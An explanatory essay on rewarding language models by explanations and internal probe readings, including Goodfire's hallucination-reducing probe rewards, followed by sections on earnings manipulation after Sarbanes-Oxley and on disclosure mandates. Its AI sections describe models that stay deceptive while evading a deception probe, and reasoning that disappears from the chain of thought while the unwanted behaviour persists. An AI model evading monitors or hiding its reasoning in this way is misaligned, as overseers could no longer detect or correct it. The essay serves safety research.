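The doughnut question shows that the two targets can favour different explanations. Someone judging only the text might prefer the original explanation, that taking a doughnut is a minor offence, to an admission that the model changed its answer to please the user. Hase and Potts's reward favours the admission because the admission reveals what the model would have answered otherwise. Cheah and colleagues make a similar objection to MARIO, an earlier method that rewards explanations for leading a separate judge to the correct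 answer. They argue that this reward favours persuasive explanations and may discourage a model from disclosing its biases.

Targets taken from behaviour cover only the influences that somebody thought to vary. The weak transfer between kinds of insertion suggests that a model may learn to disclose planted opinions but not much else. These targets also go out of date as training changes the model, and so would a reward based on the model's activations instead of its answers.

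Developers can also penalise reasoning they don't want to see. Research such as *Output Supervision Can Obfuscate the Chain of Thought* indicates that this can remove the reasoning from the text while some of the unwanted behaviour remains.

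## Rewarding a model by what a probe reads inside it

Developers can also reward a language model based on what a probe detects in a network's activations. Prasad, Watts and colleagues did this in *Features as Rewards* (2026) to make a model invent fewer facts. They work at Goodfire, which builds tools for studying the insides of neural networks.

Language models often hallucinate, stating false details such as a wrong date in a biography as fluently as true ones. Checking each claim usually takes a web search, which is expensive when every training step needs 32,768 scores. Prasad and colleagues estimate that searches alone would have cost $344,064 over the first 300 steps. Scoring with their probes cost $3,818. Probes can score claims because a model's activations often contain signs that a claim is doubtful, even when the text sounds confident.

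### From a doubtful claim to a reward

The researchers trained Gemma-3-12B-IT, a Google model with 12 billion parameters, on about 20,000 questions that call for long factual answers. A stronger model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, picked out about 5 million checkable claims in Gemma's answers and looked them up. It found support for 65%, rejected 23% and left the rest undecided. It also graded Gemma's attempts to deal with the rejected claims. The researchers used these labels to train four probes, two that find invented claims and two that score the model's response to them. Training then works as follows:

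1. Gemma writes an answer.
2. One probe locates the checkable claims, and another flags those it considers at least 70% likely to be invented.
3. In a separate prompt, the researchers tell Gemma that a grader has flagged a claim in a student's answer. Gemma chooses to keep, correct or retract the claim, and writes a short passage that does so.
4. A third probe scores corrections and a fourth scores retractions. Training makes the high-scoring passages more likely.

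Retracting is easier than correcting, because the model only has to withdraw the right claim. Before training, 69% of Gemma's retractions succeeded but only 15% of its corrections did. The researchers therefore made retractions worth less:

reward for a retraction = 0.65·(p − λ)

Here p is the probe's score, and λ rises whenever retractions make up more than 40% of the responses. At 90%, λ rises by 0.2 × (0.9 − 0.4) = 0.1 in one step. A retraction with a score of 0.8 then gets a reward of 0.46 instead of 0.52, while a good correction with the same score gets 0.8.

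The adjustment mattered. After 60 steps, the model retracted 50% of the correctly flagged inventions and corrected only 3%. After 360 steps, it retracted 36% and corrected 17%.

### Why the scoring probes read a frozen copy

The researchers feed each passage written by the model in training to a copy of the original Gemma whose weights never change, and the scoring probes read that copy's activations. If the probes read the model in training instead, a passage could earn a higher score merely because that model's activations had shifted. With the fixed copy, the same passage in the same context always gets the same score, so the model can raise its reward only by writing something different.

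The frozen copy provides this protection by keeping changes in the model's activations from affecting the score. Goodfire's announcement, also titled *Features as Rewards* (2026), attributes the protection to the fact that no gradient can flow through the probes, but reward training of this kind never sends a gradient through the scorer anyway.

The model could still learn to write passages that please the probe without being useful. The probes learned to predict whether a passage resolves an error, and had no reason to favour readable or informative writing. Prasad and colleagues therefore describe the reward as a product:

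R = legibility × substance × probe score

The original Gemma scores the first two from the text. A vague passage gets 0 for substance and receives no reward, however high its probe score, and an unreadable one loses 0.2 points. A stricter check limits the reward for corrections that are less informative than the original claim. For example, replacing "born in 1921" with "born in the twentieth century" makes the claim safer but less specific. A further penalty discourages large changes from an earlier version of the model.

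### Where the 58% comes from

The complete system reduced invented claims by 58% on 999 new questions. Gemini again checked the facts. The table shows the average number of invented claims per answer over three training runs.

| What is counted | Invented claims per answer | Share of the original number removed |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 17.5 | |
| Trained model writing on its own | 15.8 | 10% |
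| Trained model with corrections placed in its text | 9.6 | a further 35% |
| The same text, not counting claims that the corrections resolve | 7.4 | a further 13% |

Only the first 10 points remain when the trained model runs without the probes and corrections. Goodfire describes only this part as a change in the model's underlying behaviour. These 10 points are good evidence of a real response, because the reward applied only to the corrective passages, not to the answers. The model did not achieve them by saying less, since it made 63.4 claims per answer, compared with 63.6 before training. In blind comparisons, Gemini preferred the trained model's answers 50.9% of the time, so their general quality was about the same.

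The probes were trained on Gemini's labels and may share its mistakes, so Gemini is not a fully independent check. Prasad and colleagues checked more than 500 examples by hand to reduce this risk.

Two comparisons suggest that not just any training on corrections would have produced the 10% fall in invented claims. When the researchers trained Gemma to imitate the example corrections and retractions, it handled flagged claims better but invented as many as before. In an earlier version of the project, they used Gemma's own written ratings as the reward, and it invented more. They did not repeat the ratings experiment with the final method, and they ran the imitation test only once.

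The next 35 points come from how corrections affect what the model writes next. A correction near the start can prevent later claims from building on the error, and may also make the model more careful. The text becomes more accurate, but much of the improvement depends on the inserted passages rather than on training. Even the untrained model went from 17.5 invented claims to 13.0 when the researchers inserted its own, weaker corrections into its text. The trained model may also have improved partly by making fewer claims, since the number fell to 59.1 per answer.

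The last 13 points are closest to added reporting, because the model still invents the claim but then corrects or retracts it. The probes caught 56% of the invented claims in these texts, and the model properly corrected or retracted 58% of those. Out of every 100 invented claims, the model corrected about 12, retracted 20, mishandled 24 that the probes had caught, and left 44 that the probes had missed.

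The headline figure also uses the best of 32 attempts at each correction. With a single attempt, the results for the three runs give a total reduction of about 57% for the trained model and 31% for the untrained one with the same probes. Training therefore added about 25 percentage points to the reduction from monitoring and correction alone.

### Giving up true claims

The probes also wrongly flag about one true claim per answer. The model kept between 29% and 44% of these claims before training, depending on the run, and almost none after. This is because the published reward rules give points for good corrections and retractions but none for defending a correct claim.

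The 58% already includes these lost true statements as errors, so the system is still far more accurate overall. But the model has learned to back down when told in the prompt that a grader has doubts. A test in which users wrongly dispute true statements would show whether it also does this in ordinary conversation.

In one answer about *Silverthorne Lumber Co. v. United States*, the model corrected a false detail about a raid. It later retracted its description of the investigation, wrote that it knew of no such case, and then alternated between discussing the case and denying any knowledge of it. About 3% of answers went wrong in this way.

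### Whether the probes still worked

The probes that detect invented claims caught 62% of those in Gemma's unedited answers before training and 61% afterwards, when they read the trained model's own activations. If training had taught the model to hide its inventions from these probes, that share should have fallen. However, the probes were used only to select which claims the model should reconsider, not to supply the reward.

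Training had put more direct pressure on the scoring probes. To test them, Prasad and colleagues had the trained model write 32 responses to each flagged claim and used the probes to pick one. When the probes read the original model's activations, the chosen response corrected the claim about 23% of the time and properly retracted it about 32% of the time. The results were almost identical when the probes read the trained model's activations.

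The probes also remained more useful than Gemma's own ratings. The untrained model wrote 256 responses to each claim. Selecting responses with the probes resolved 34% of the invented claims, while selecting from the same responses using Gemma's written ratings resolved 22%. The activations evidently held information about the quality of a correction that was missing from those ratings.

### Training against a deception probe

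Facts are a fairly easy case, because a model can often earn the reward by stating what it knows and admitting what it doesn't. In *The Obfuscation Atlas*, Taufeeque, Heimersheim and colleagues (2026) studied a harder case. They gave models programming tasks where cheating could earn a high reward, then subtracted points when a probe detected deception.

Some of the resulting models were honest, while others remained deceptive without triggering the probe, so a low reading could not show whether a model was honest. Training usually produced honest models when the researchers combined a strong penalty for detected deception with a strong constraint that kept the model close to the original. The constraint probably discourages unusual ways of avoiding detection. The conference abstract describes this combination as reliable, though the version on the research institute's site says only that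 it can produce honest models.

Taufeeque and colleagues also found that, with or without the penalty, a model's activations can drift during reinforcement learning until the probe no longer responds to deception. They argue mathematically that, in this kind of training, the penalty itself encourages changes only in what the model writes.

### Should developers ever train on internal readings?

Goodfire's plans set off a public dispute in February 2026. *Goodfire and training on interpretability* (Benson, 2026) states the critics' rule that optimising a model against a tool for reading its internals eventually degrades the tool. Some call such training "the most forbidden technique". If the warning signs disappear afterwards, a developer can't tell whether the bad behaviour has gone too. The critics would rather keep these tools for inspection. Developers do use them this way. Anthropic,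 for example, has monitored activations on a large scale in transcripts from reinforcement learning.

In *It Is Reasonable to Research How to Use Model Internals in Training* (2026), Neel Nanda, who studies model internals at Google DeepMind, argues for more research on this kind of training. He writes that all training optimises an imperfect stand-in for good behaviour, and that only experiments can show whether internal readings are a worse stand-in than outputs. He adds that researchers can read a model in many ways, and that training which makes one method unreliable may leave the others working. He is more worried about repeatedly retraining the probe while the model trains, because this pushes the model towards becoming unreadable to any probe.

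One critic replied that companies tend to use a helpful method until someone proves it hides problems, which puts the burden of proof on the wrong side. Nanda answered that outside researchers could easily test for such harm.

Goodfire's *Intentionally designing the future of AI* (2026) proposes using tools that need little compute for training and separate, more thorough tools for testing. It acknowledges that the simplest approach, sending gradients through a probe to remove an unwanted behaviour, trains the model to evade the probe. It also acknowledges that separating the tools could fail if they all rely on the same assumptions about how models store information.

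The results of Prasad and colleagues count against a strict version of the critics' rule, at least for 360 steps of training. Both pairs of probes still worked, and the model invented fewer facts. But no single experiment can refute a rule about what happens "eventually", and the researchers acknowledge that more training might change the result.

Their experiment also tests a mild form of the practice. A fixed network processes text and a small probe turns the network's activations into a score, which is close to how developers have long built ordinary reward models. A commenter on Nanda's post makes a similar comparison. The results provide little evidence about what would happen if the reward depended on the trained model's own activations.

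The drift that Taufeeque and colleagues found is a problem for both sides, because a probe can stop working even if nobody trains on it. Keeping the probe out of the reward therefore does not guarantee that its readings stay reliable. Developers would have to retest it after any substantial training, using cases in which they already know whether the model is being deceptive.

A probe's reading is much easier to check independently when it concerns facts than when it concerns motives. Prasad and colleagues could look up a claim to find out whether the model had invented it, but no web search can establish whether a model intends to deceive its developers. An internal reading may be one of the few checks available for motives. The critics' caution about rewarding a model by such readings is most persuasive in that case, because an evasive model and an honest one could produce the same reading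 on the probe used in training.

Allowing probe-based rewards when some measures stay out of training is therefore reasonable only if those measures can fail independently of the rewarded one. The probes that found invented claims are encouraging because they supplied no reward and still worked after training. But they read the same layers of the same network as the scoring probes and were trained using the same grader. A stronger test would reward a model using one kind of internal reading, then check whether a very different kind can detect deception that the researchers had planted.

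## A law against manipulated accounts

Investors judge a company largely by its reported earnings, which gives managers a reason to raise the figure even when the business has not improved. After accounting scandals at Enron, WorldCom and other companies, the United States adopted the Sarbanes-Oxley Act in July 2002. It required chief executives and chief financial officers to certify their company's accounts and to return incentive pay after serious breaches of the reporting rules. Researchers have since studied whether managers stopped inflating earnings or found another way to do it.

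### Two ways to raise earnings

Suppose a company delivers $100 of goods in December and the customers pay in January. The company counts the $100 in this year's earnings, although no cash has arrived. Accountants call this difference between earnings and cash flow an accrual.

Accruals require estimates, because some customers never pay. If the company expects to lose $5, it should report $95. A manager who wants to report $98 can estimate the loss at $2. When customers fail to pay $5 the following year, the company must record the other $3 as a loss. The manager has moved $3 of earnings from one year to another without changing the business or its cash.

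A manager can also change the company's operations before the year ends. Roychowdhury (2006), in *Earnings management through real activities manipulation*, studies three methods. The manager can cut research, advertising or maintenance, offer discounts that bring forward next year's sales, or produce more goods than the company can sell.

Overproduction raises reported earnings because accountants spread a factory's fixed costs over everything it makes. Suppose a factory has fixed costs of $1 million, spends $10 on materials for each unit, and can sell 10,000 units. If it makes 10,000, each costs $110, and the company subtracts $1.1 million from its sales revenue. If it makes 20,000, each costs $60, and the company subtracts only $600,000 for the 10,000 it sold. Reported earnings rise by $500,000, although the company has spent an extra $100,000 on materials and has 10,000 unsold units.

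Changing an estimate is a reporting response. Overproducing is a real response, but not one that the standard-setters wanted. *Earnings Management, Conservatism, and Earnings Quality* (Ewert and Wagenhofer, 2011) explains that accounting standards often cannot prevent this kind of real response, because they cannot distinguish a normal transaction from one that a manager carried out only to raise earnings. Regulators also seem to pursue such responses less. Roychowdhury notes that a study of US enforcement actions over inflated earnings listed none that concerned pricing, production or discretionary spending.

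### Estimating manipulation from the accounts

Managers don't announce either kind of manipulation, so researchers predict what a company's figures would normally be and treat the difference as a sign of it. A common formula for normal accruals, N, is

N/A = k₁/A + k₂(ΔR − ΔU)/A + k₃E/A

Here A is the company's total assets at the start of the year, ΔR is the growth in its sales, ΔU is the growth in unpaid customer bills, and E is the value of its property and equipment. Growing companies usually have more accruals, and companies with more equipment record more depreciation. Researchers estimate the k values from companies in the same industry and year. They subtract ΔU when making the prediction because a manager may have inflated sales made on credit. The abnormal accruals are the actual accruals minus N.

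For operations, Roychowdhury looks at cash flow, production costs and discretionary spending, which includes research, advertising and administration. Production costs are the cost of goods sold plus the increase in inventory. In the factory example, overproduction lowers the cost of goods sold but raises production costs from $1.1 million to $1.2 million. The table shows how each method should change the three measures, relative to what is normal for the company's sales.

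| Method | Cash flow | Production costs | Discretionary spending |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discounts or easy credit | Lower | Higher | No direct effect |
| Overproduction | Lower | Higher | No direct effect |
| Cuts to research, advertising or maintenance | Higher | No direct effect | Lower |

Normal discretionary spending depends on the previous year's sales, S:

D/A = 0.1524 + 2.748/A + 0.1596·S/A

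These are Roychowdhury's average values across industries and years, with amounts in millions of dollars. A company with assets of $100 million and previous sales of $140 million would normally spend about $40.3 million. If it spent $35 million, its abnormal spending would be −$5.3 million, or −5.3% of assets.

Roychowdhury applied these measures to 21,758 annual accounts of American companies from 1987 to 2001. He concentrated on 503 cases in which a company reported a profit of less than 0.5% of its assets, since managers trying to avoid a loss would often report a profit that small. The table shows how these cases differed from two comparison groups, after controlling for size, profit and market valuation.

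| Abnormal amount, as a share of assets | Compared with all other cases | Compared with cases near zero profit |
|---|---|---|
| Cash flow | −2.0 points | −1.7 points |
| Discretionary spending | −5.9 points | −1.8 points |
| Production costs | +5.0 points | +2.8 points |

The second comparison is fairer because it leaves out companies with very large profits or losses. The difference in spending shrinks by more than two thirds, but all three measures still point to manipulation. In this group, production costs were highest for companies with profits just above zero. Bad business conditions could also raise production costs, but to explain this pattern they would have to be worse for companies with tiny profits than for companies with losses.

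### Before and after the Act

The best-known study of the Act is by Cohen, Dey and Lys (2004), in *Real and Accrual-based Earnings Management in the Pre- and Post-Sarbanes Oxley Periods*, which they published in 2008 after extending it. They used 87,217 annual accounts from 8,157 American companies outside finance, covering 1987 to 2005. For each measure, they estimated a yearly trend and the departures from it in the scandal years, 2000 and 2001, and in the years from 2002 on:

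measure = a + b·(year − 1987) + c·(scandal years) + d·(2002 onwards)

For accruals, they used the absolute value of the abnormal amount because inflated accruals reverse later. The table gives their results as percentages of assets. The last column combines them as d − c + 3b, the change from the middle of the scandal years to the middle of the later period, three years later.

| Measure | Trend per year (b) | 2000–2001 (c) | 2002–2005 (d) | Implied change |
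|---|---|---|---|---|
| Size of abnormal accruals | +0.3 | +2.7 | −1.5 | −3.3 |
| Abnormal production costs | −0.2 | +0.8 | +3.2 | +1.8 |
| Abnormal discretionary spending | +0.5 | +0.8 | −1.1 | −0.4 |
| Abnormal cash flow | −0.3 | −0.7 | +0.7 | +0.5 |

Abnormal accruals fell sharply after the Act, while production costs rose and discretionary spending fell slightly. We would expect this pattern if managers had moved from adjusting estimates to changing operations. Cash flow also rose, which fits spending cuts but not discounts or overproduction.

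The accounting scandals provide some independent support for the accrual measure, since all but one of the companies involved were among those with the largest abnormal accruals in 2000 and 2001. But a large abnormal accrual doesn't prove manipulation. When Cohen and colleagues read the accounts of 12 companies with very high values, they found that more than half had large write-offs or restructuring charges, which can be legitimate.

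Their main measure of operational manipulation is harder to interpret. They put the three operational measures on a common scale and added them, apparently without reversing any signs, so overproducing raises a company's score but cutting research lowers the spending part of it. This index was 0.033 above its trend in the scandal years and 0.041 above it afterwards. Since the trend was falling by 0.005 a year, the average index was slightly lower after the Act than in the scandal years. The separate figures for production costs and spending are better evidence of a shift.

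Cohen and colleagues also examined companies that had only just met a target. Among those that narrowly avoided a loss, abnormal accruals fell from 7.3% of assets before the Act to 5.2% after it, and the index rose from −0.114 to 0.010. Abnormal accruals also fell and the index also rose among companies that narrowly matched the previous year's earnings or analysts' forecasts. Yet in both periods, these companies scored lower on the index than other companies. If the index measured manipulation well, the companies with the strongest motive to manipulate should have scored higher.

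The researchers cite the negative correlation between abnormal accruals and the index as further evidence that managers substitute one method for the other. Part of that correlation is arithmetic, because cash flow is one of the three parts of the index and accruals are earnings minus cash flow. For a given level of earnings, higher cash flow means lower accruals.

### What executives said they would do

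Graham, Harvey and Rajgopal (2005) surveyed financial executives for *The economic implications of corporate financial reporting*. They received answers from 401 companies, most by e-mail and about a third at a conference in New York in November 2003.

78% of those who answered would give up some economic value for smoother earnings. In a passage that Cohen and colleagues quote, 80% said they would cut discretionary spending such as research, advertising and maintenance to meet an earnings target. 55.3% would delay a new project even if this meant a small sacrifice in value. The executives were more reluctant to adjust accounting estimates, even within the rules.

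These answers make the suspected motive more credible, since the executives were admitting to choices that harm their own companies. They are weaker evidence that the Act changed anything, because the survey took place only after it passed. Roychowdhury mentions a 1990 survey in which executives also preferred changing operations to adjusting accruals. Graham and colleagues suggest that the stigma of accounting fraud after Enron may have contributed to the reluctance they found. It could have made executives less willing to manipulate estimates, or just less willing to admit it. Only 10.4% of the people approached took part, and they may not be typical.

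*Value Destruction and Financial Reporting Decisions* (2006) argues that companies destroy more value by pursuing earnings targets than investors lost in the well-known frauds of the time. If so, a law that led managers to replace false estimates with harmful operating decisions could leave shareholders worse off.

### The arithmetic of substitution

A simple calculation shows how a law against one method can increase the other. Suppose a manager must raise reported earnings by 10 to meet a target. An amount x comes from estimates and an amount y from operations, so x + y = 10. The manager's total cost is

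ax² + by²

The weights a and b measure how harmful each method is. For estimates, the harm might be the risk of being caught, and for operations, the damage to the business. Squaring makes each additional unit more harmful than the last, as it would be if a manager made the least harmful cuts first.

The total cost is lowest when one more unit costs the same through estimates as through operations. Those costs are 2ax and 2by, so the manager chooses x and y such that ax = by. Suppose that a, the weight on estimates, is 1 and b, the weight on operations, is 4, and that the law then raises a to 4.

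| | Estimates | Operations | Cost of estimates | Cost of operations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the law (a = 1, b = 4) | 8 | 2 | 64 | 16 |
| After the law (a = 4, b = 4) | 5 | 5 | 100 | 100 |

Manipulation of estimates falls from 8 to 5, but reported earnings are still inflated by 10, and the damage to operations rises from 16 to 100. A regulator who measured only accruals would see only the first change and count it as a success.

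The result depends on the manager meeting the target however much that costs. Suppose missing it costs the manager 150. Before the law, manipulation costs 80 in total, so the manager meets the target. After the law, it costs 200, so the manager stops both kinds of manipulation and reports the honest figure. A strict law can therefore reduce operational manipulation at some companies and increase it at others.

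### When investors trust earnings more

Ewert and Wagenhofer reached a similar conclusion in 2005 with a different model. In their model, a higher reported figure always raises the share price, so the manager has no fixed gap to close. The size of the increase depends on how much investors trust reported earnings.

The investors know that managers inflate earnings, and they allow for it, so a company whose manager reports honestly looks worse than it is. But they don't know exactly how much each manager has inflated the figure. Stricter rules reduce this uncertainty, so investors respond more strongly to each dollar of reported earnings. Each dollar that a manager adds through operations is then worth more too.

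We can adapt the earlier calculation to show the difference. If each unit of reported earnings is worth p to the manager, the aim is to maximise

p(x + y) − ax² − by²

The best choices are x = p/(2a) and y = p/(2b). The values in the table are invented so that the starting point is the same as before.

| | a | b | p | Estimates | Operations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the law | 1 | 4 | 16 | 8 | 2 |
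| After the law, same trust | 4 | 4 | 16 | 2 | 2 |
| After the law, more trust | 4 | 4 | 24 | 3 | 3 |

Without a target, making estimates more costly to manipulate would by itself leave manipulation of operations at 2. It rises to 3 only because investors trust earnings more. Total manipulation falls from 10 to 6, so the reports become more accurate, but the damage to operations rises from 16 to 36. Regulators could therefore get more accurate reports and still make companies' conduct worse.

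### Using estimates to make up the difference

The two calculations give different predictions for what a manager does when a change to operations goes badly. A manager can cut spending or offer discounts only during the year, but can adjust many estimates after it ends, when the results are known. If the manager has a target and a gap of 10 to close, a discount campaign that brings in 3 leaves 7 to find through estimates, and one that brings in nothing leaves all 10. Without a target, x depends only on p and a, so the campaign's result doesn't affect the estimates.

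Zang (2012), in *Evidence on the Trade-Off between Real Activities Manipulation and Accrual-Based Earnings Management*, found that managers adjust their accruals according to how much operational manipulation they have achieved, which fits a manager with a target to meet. She also found that they choose between the two methods according to their relative costs, as the first calculation assumes.

This order of events also explains why a manager might not rely on estimates alone. Roychowdhury points out that the gap at the end of the year may be too large to cover by adjusting accruals, and by then it is too late to change operations.

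### Was it the law?

Zang's results make substitution plausible but do not show that the Act caused it. The scandals had also made investors, auditors and regulators more watchful, and Cohen and colleagues do not credit the Act alone. Executive pay had changed too. When Cohen and colleagues accounted for stock options and other pay, the unusual rise in accruals during the scandal years disappeared. The later decline remained, but it was largest where executives held many options they could not yet exercise.

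The recession that began in 2001 is another possible explanation. Companies with falling sales may cut research, offer discounts and be left with unsold goods for ordinary business reasons. Cohen and colleagues still found the changes after 2002 when they controlled for economic growth, but a national growth figure doesn't measure the conditions each company faced.

A group of similar companies that the law did not affect would help separate these causes. Leuz and Wysocki (2015) report in *The Economics of Disclosure and Financial Reporting Regulation* that such groups are often hard to find and that causal evidence on reporting rules is still relatively rare.

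Researchers also dispute the measures of operational manipulation. Studies compare a company's costs with those of others in its industry (Srivastava, 2019), but those companies can have different strategies. A shop that competes on price has high production costs relative to its sales and may spend little on advertising, so it could look like a manipulator every year.

Comparing companies with their industry's normal level can also hide the effect of a national law. If the Act had led every company in an industry to cut research by the same proportion, the normal level would have fallen too, and the measure would have missed most of the change. Comparing companies that just met a target with others in their industry partly avoids this problem, because only some companies are close to a target in any year.

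Later studies disagree about whether operational manipulation rose. Pincus, Wu and Hwang (2020), in *Did Accrual Earnings Management Decline and Real Earnings Management Increase Post-SOX?*, had mixed success in replicating the original results. They supported many of the original conclusions, but found that the time trends depended on research design choices and that the link between the two methods weakened after the Act. *Earnings management in the short- and long-term post-regulation periods*, which covers 1996 to 2018, finds that both kinds of manipulation fell soon after the new rules. Accrual manipulation later returned to its old level, while operational manipulation stayed lower.

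The evidence is therefore much stronger for the short-term fall in accrual manipulation than for the rise in operational manipulation. If both fell, many managers may have given up on their targets because manipulation had become too costly.

### The same arithmetic in a classifier

A classifier has no motive to mislead anyone, but an attribution penalty can lead to the same kind of substitution. In the X-ray example, suppose a simple linear classifier adds up evidence from the metal marker and from the position of the patient's shoulders. It needs a total of 10 to fit the training labels. The marker has the value 1 when it is present, and the shoulder cue has the value 0.5, so the condition is

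w₁ + 0.5w₂ = 10

where w₁ and w₂ are the classifier's weights. Ordinary training often includes a small penalty on the squared weights, w₁² + w₂². If x is the marker's contribution and y is the contribution of the shoulders, then w₁ = x and w₂ = 2y, and the penalty becomes

x² + 4y²

This formula is the same as the manager's cost before the law, so the classifier takes 8 from the marker and 2 from the shoulders. The developer now penalises the gradient on the marker, which is w₁ in a linear classifier, by adding 3w₁² to the loss. This raises the coefficient of w₁² from 1 to 4. The contributions become 5 and 5, and the classifier fits the training labels as well as before.

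A stronger penalty makes the marker's attribution look even better. If the developer adds 99w₁² instead, the marker contributes about 0.4 and the shoulders about 9.6. The heat map hardly highlights the marker, and removing it would hardly change the score, but the diagnosis now depends almost entirely on the shoulders, the other shortcut. Li, Evtimov and colleagues observed a similar shift in their pictures of cars.

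The outcome is better if the classifier can also use signs of disease in the lungs. If these signs are as easy to use as the shoulders, the strong penalty leaves about 4.9 on the signs, 4.9 on the shoulders and 0.2 on the marker, so the developer has fixed about half of the problem.

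## Mine safety records, carbon reports and pollution audits

Researchers who study earnings have to infer manipulation from the accounts themselves, which is partly why they disagree about the effects of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act. Injuries and pollution are easier to check because inspectors and instruments can measure them at the mine or factory. Several studies use such measurements to test whether companies that had to report on their conduct also changed it.

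### How a report can change a decision

Kanodia and Sapra (2016) explain how accounting rules affect a company's decisions in *A Real Effects Perspective to Accounting Measurement and Disclosure*. Managers anticipate how investors will interpret a decision once it appears in the accounts, and choose accordingly.

Most older theories leave this out. As Kanodia explains, they treat the amount that a company will eventually pay its shareholders, u, as fixed, and a report, y, as a noisy signal of it:

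y = u + ε

Here ε is random error. In such a theory, a more accurate report can change the share price but not u. Kanodia objects that shareholders almost never wait for a final payout. They get much of their money by selling shares, so a manager who acts for them has to care about the price, which depends on what investors believe the company is doing.

*Real effects* (2025), a set of lecture slides, gives two conditions under which this distorts investment. The manager and the investors must have different aims, for example because the manager has to sell shares soon after the report. The manager must also know something that investors don't and have no credible way to tell them.

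Kanodia and Sapra apply the idea to spending on new equipment and other investments. Chicago Booth's *The Observer Effect in Accounting* explains that outsiders can easily see how much cash leaves a company, but not how much of it pays for investment and how much for running costs. A simplified version with invented numbers works as follows:

1. A company has $100 million in cash left after its running costs. It could spend $20 million on a machine that will bring in $30 million later.
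2. Investors expect the company's operations to keep producing cash, so they value each dollar of operating cash at $5. They add the cash the company still holds, and $1.50 for every dollar they believe it has invested.
3. Without the machine, they value the company at 100 + 5 × 100 = $600 million.
4. With the machine, the company holds $80 million. If the accounts correctly show $20 million of investment, the value is 80 + 5 × 100 + 30 = $610 million, so the manager buys the machine.
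5. If the accounts show only the total spending, investors may mistake the $20 million for higher running costs. The value is then 80 + 5 × 80 = $480 million, and a manager who must sell shares soon does not buy the machine.

If investors recognise a share s of the spending as investment, the value is 480 + 130s. This exceeds 600 only when s is above about 0.92, so a modest error in the accounts can prevent a worthwhile purchase.

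Investors can't solve the problem by assuming that every company buys the machine. A manager could then skip the purchase and report $100 million in cash, and investors would conclude that operations had produced $120 million. They would value the company at $730 million, so managers would stop buying machines and the assumption would be wrong.

In Kanodia and Sapra's full model, according to Chicago Booth, investors' inferences from earnings tend to improve investment, while their inferences from cash flow make it less efficient. Measuring investment more accurately is therefore likely to improve it. In the example, buying the machine cuts cash flow from 100 to 80 but leaves this year's earnings at 100 if the accountants classify the purchase correctly.

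### Safety records that were already public

The Dodd-Frank Act, a 2010 US financial reform law, provided an unusually clean test of whether disclosure affects conduct. It required mine owners registered with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), mainly companies that sell shares or bonds to the public, to include their safety records in their financial reports. *How Disclosure Requirements Move Markets* lists safety violations, official orders, legal actions and deaths among the required contents.

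These records were already public elsewhere. Christensen, Floyd and colleagues (2017), in *The real effects of mandated information on social responsibility in financial reports*, could therefore study the effect of moving known facts to a place where investors would see them. They compared mines whose owners had to comply with mines whose owners did not. The estimated effect is

(after − before, SEC-registered owners) − (after − before, other owners)

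Researchers call this a difference-in-differences design. The second bracket removes changes that affected all mines, such as a general improvement in safety equipment.

Woody's *Academics Assess Benefits of Disclosure as Tool for Social Change* summarises the results for 151 registered mine owners. Citations for safety violations per inspection hour fell by about 11%, and injuries fell by 13%. Labour productivity also fell, although Christensen and colleagues called the evidence for this only suggestive in an earlier version of the study.

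The citations are good evidence of a real response because government inspectors issue them and they are counted per hour of inspection, so fewer inspections alone would not lower the figure. Injury figures are weaker evidence because mine operators report injuries themselves and could leave some out. But miners also produced less per hour, which slower, more careful work would explain and concealment would not.

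The law may have worked by making investors more aware of safety. *Can Securities Regulation Solve Social Problems?*, another early version of the study, found that companies lost an average of 0.39% of their value when they disclosed an "imminent danger" order. Christensen and colleagues also cite changes in mutual funds' holdings as a sign that investors were paying attention.

### A carbon figure in the annual report

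In 2013, Britain began requiring companies incorporated there and listed on major stock exchanges to publish their greenhouse gas emissions in their annual reports. The law did not require them to reduce those emissions. *The impact of carbon disclosure mandates on emissions and financial operating performance* (Downar, Ernstberger and colleagues, 2021) tested whether the companies cut them anyway.

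Downar and colleagues measured the result using data from the European Union's emissions trading scheme rather than the annual reports. Large industrial sites already had to report their emissions under the scheme, in which companies need an allowance for every tonne they emit. Accredited outsiders verify these figures, and the method appears not to have changed when the British law took effect. The researchers traced each site to its owner and added up the emissions, which any member of the public could in principle have done before the law.

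They compared 24 British companies with about a hundred listed companies in other European countries from 2009 to 2018, using the equation

ln E = α·(British × after the law) + controls + company effects + year effects

E is a company's yearly emissions. The company effects account for permanent differences between companies, and the year effects account for changes that affected all of them. The estimate of α was −0.077, which Downar and colleagues describe as a fall of about 8% in emissions. Emissions also fell by about 10% relative to sales, so the companies had not simply shrunk. Gross profit margins did not change significantly.

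The size of the effect is uncertain, as other analyses show.

| Analysis | Fall in emissions |
|---|---|
| Main result | about 8% |
| Each British company paired with a similar foreign one | about 10% |
| Fewer years before the law | about 5% to 10% |
| Sites that closed temporarily or permanently included | about 24% to 26% |
| Jouvenot and Krueger | about 16% |

Closing a site reduces emissions, but a company may close one for reasons unrelated to disclosure, so the main analysis leaves closures out. The last row comes from *Mandatory Corporate Carbon Disclosure* (Jouvenot and Krueger, 2019), which studied the same law using emissions that companies had reported voluntarily and estimates by private data firms. A 2020 version of the paper by Downar and colleagues also found a larger fall, of 14% to 18%, and a 9% rise in production costs that was no longer significant in the published version.

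The British companies' emissions fell as soon as the law took effect and stayed lower than the foreign companies' for about two years, but then the two groups converged again. Readers may have lost interest in the new figures, or the British companies may have made early cuts that the others made later.

Downar and colleagues also measured only direct emissions, which come from a company's own sites. A company can lower these by shutting its power plant and buying electricity, or by paying a supplier to do its most polluting work, which is substitution if the emissions merely move. British companies did have to report emissions from purchased electricity, but the wider supply chain is a much larger gap. *The Effect of Mandatory Carbon Disclosure Along Global Supply Chains* cites an estimate that supply-chain emissions average 11.4 times direct and purchased-electricity emissions combined.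 Downar and colleagues also could not observe sites outside Europe, although they cite a study that found no sign of multinationals moving emissions between countries.

All the companies under the law were British, so another change in Britain could have caused part of the fall. Downar and colleagues excluded energy suppliers because Britain introduced an extra carbon charge for electricity producers in the same year. They could not rule out effects from other parts of the law, which also required companies to report more broadly on environmental matters.

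### Reported releases and measured air

The United States has required factories to report releases of toxic chemicals since the 1980s. These reports make up the Toxics Release Inventory, which covers more than 21,000 facilities. The polluters supply the figures themselves, as ProPublica explains. In *Assessing the Accuracy of Self-Reported Data*, De Marchi and Hamilton (2006) compared reported emissions with concentrations measured by government air monitors. They found that large drops in reported emissions did not always come with similar drops in the monitor readings.

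A mismatch between the inventory and the air monitors shows that a falling total in the inventory is not enough evidence that the air has become cleaner. It doesn't prove that a particular factory lied, because a monitor also measures pollution from other sources, and the wind may carry a factory's emissions elsewhere.

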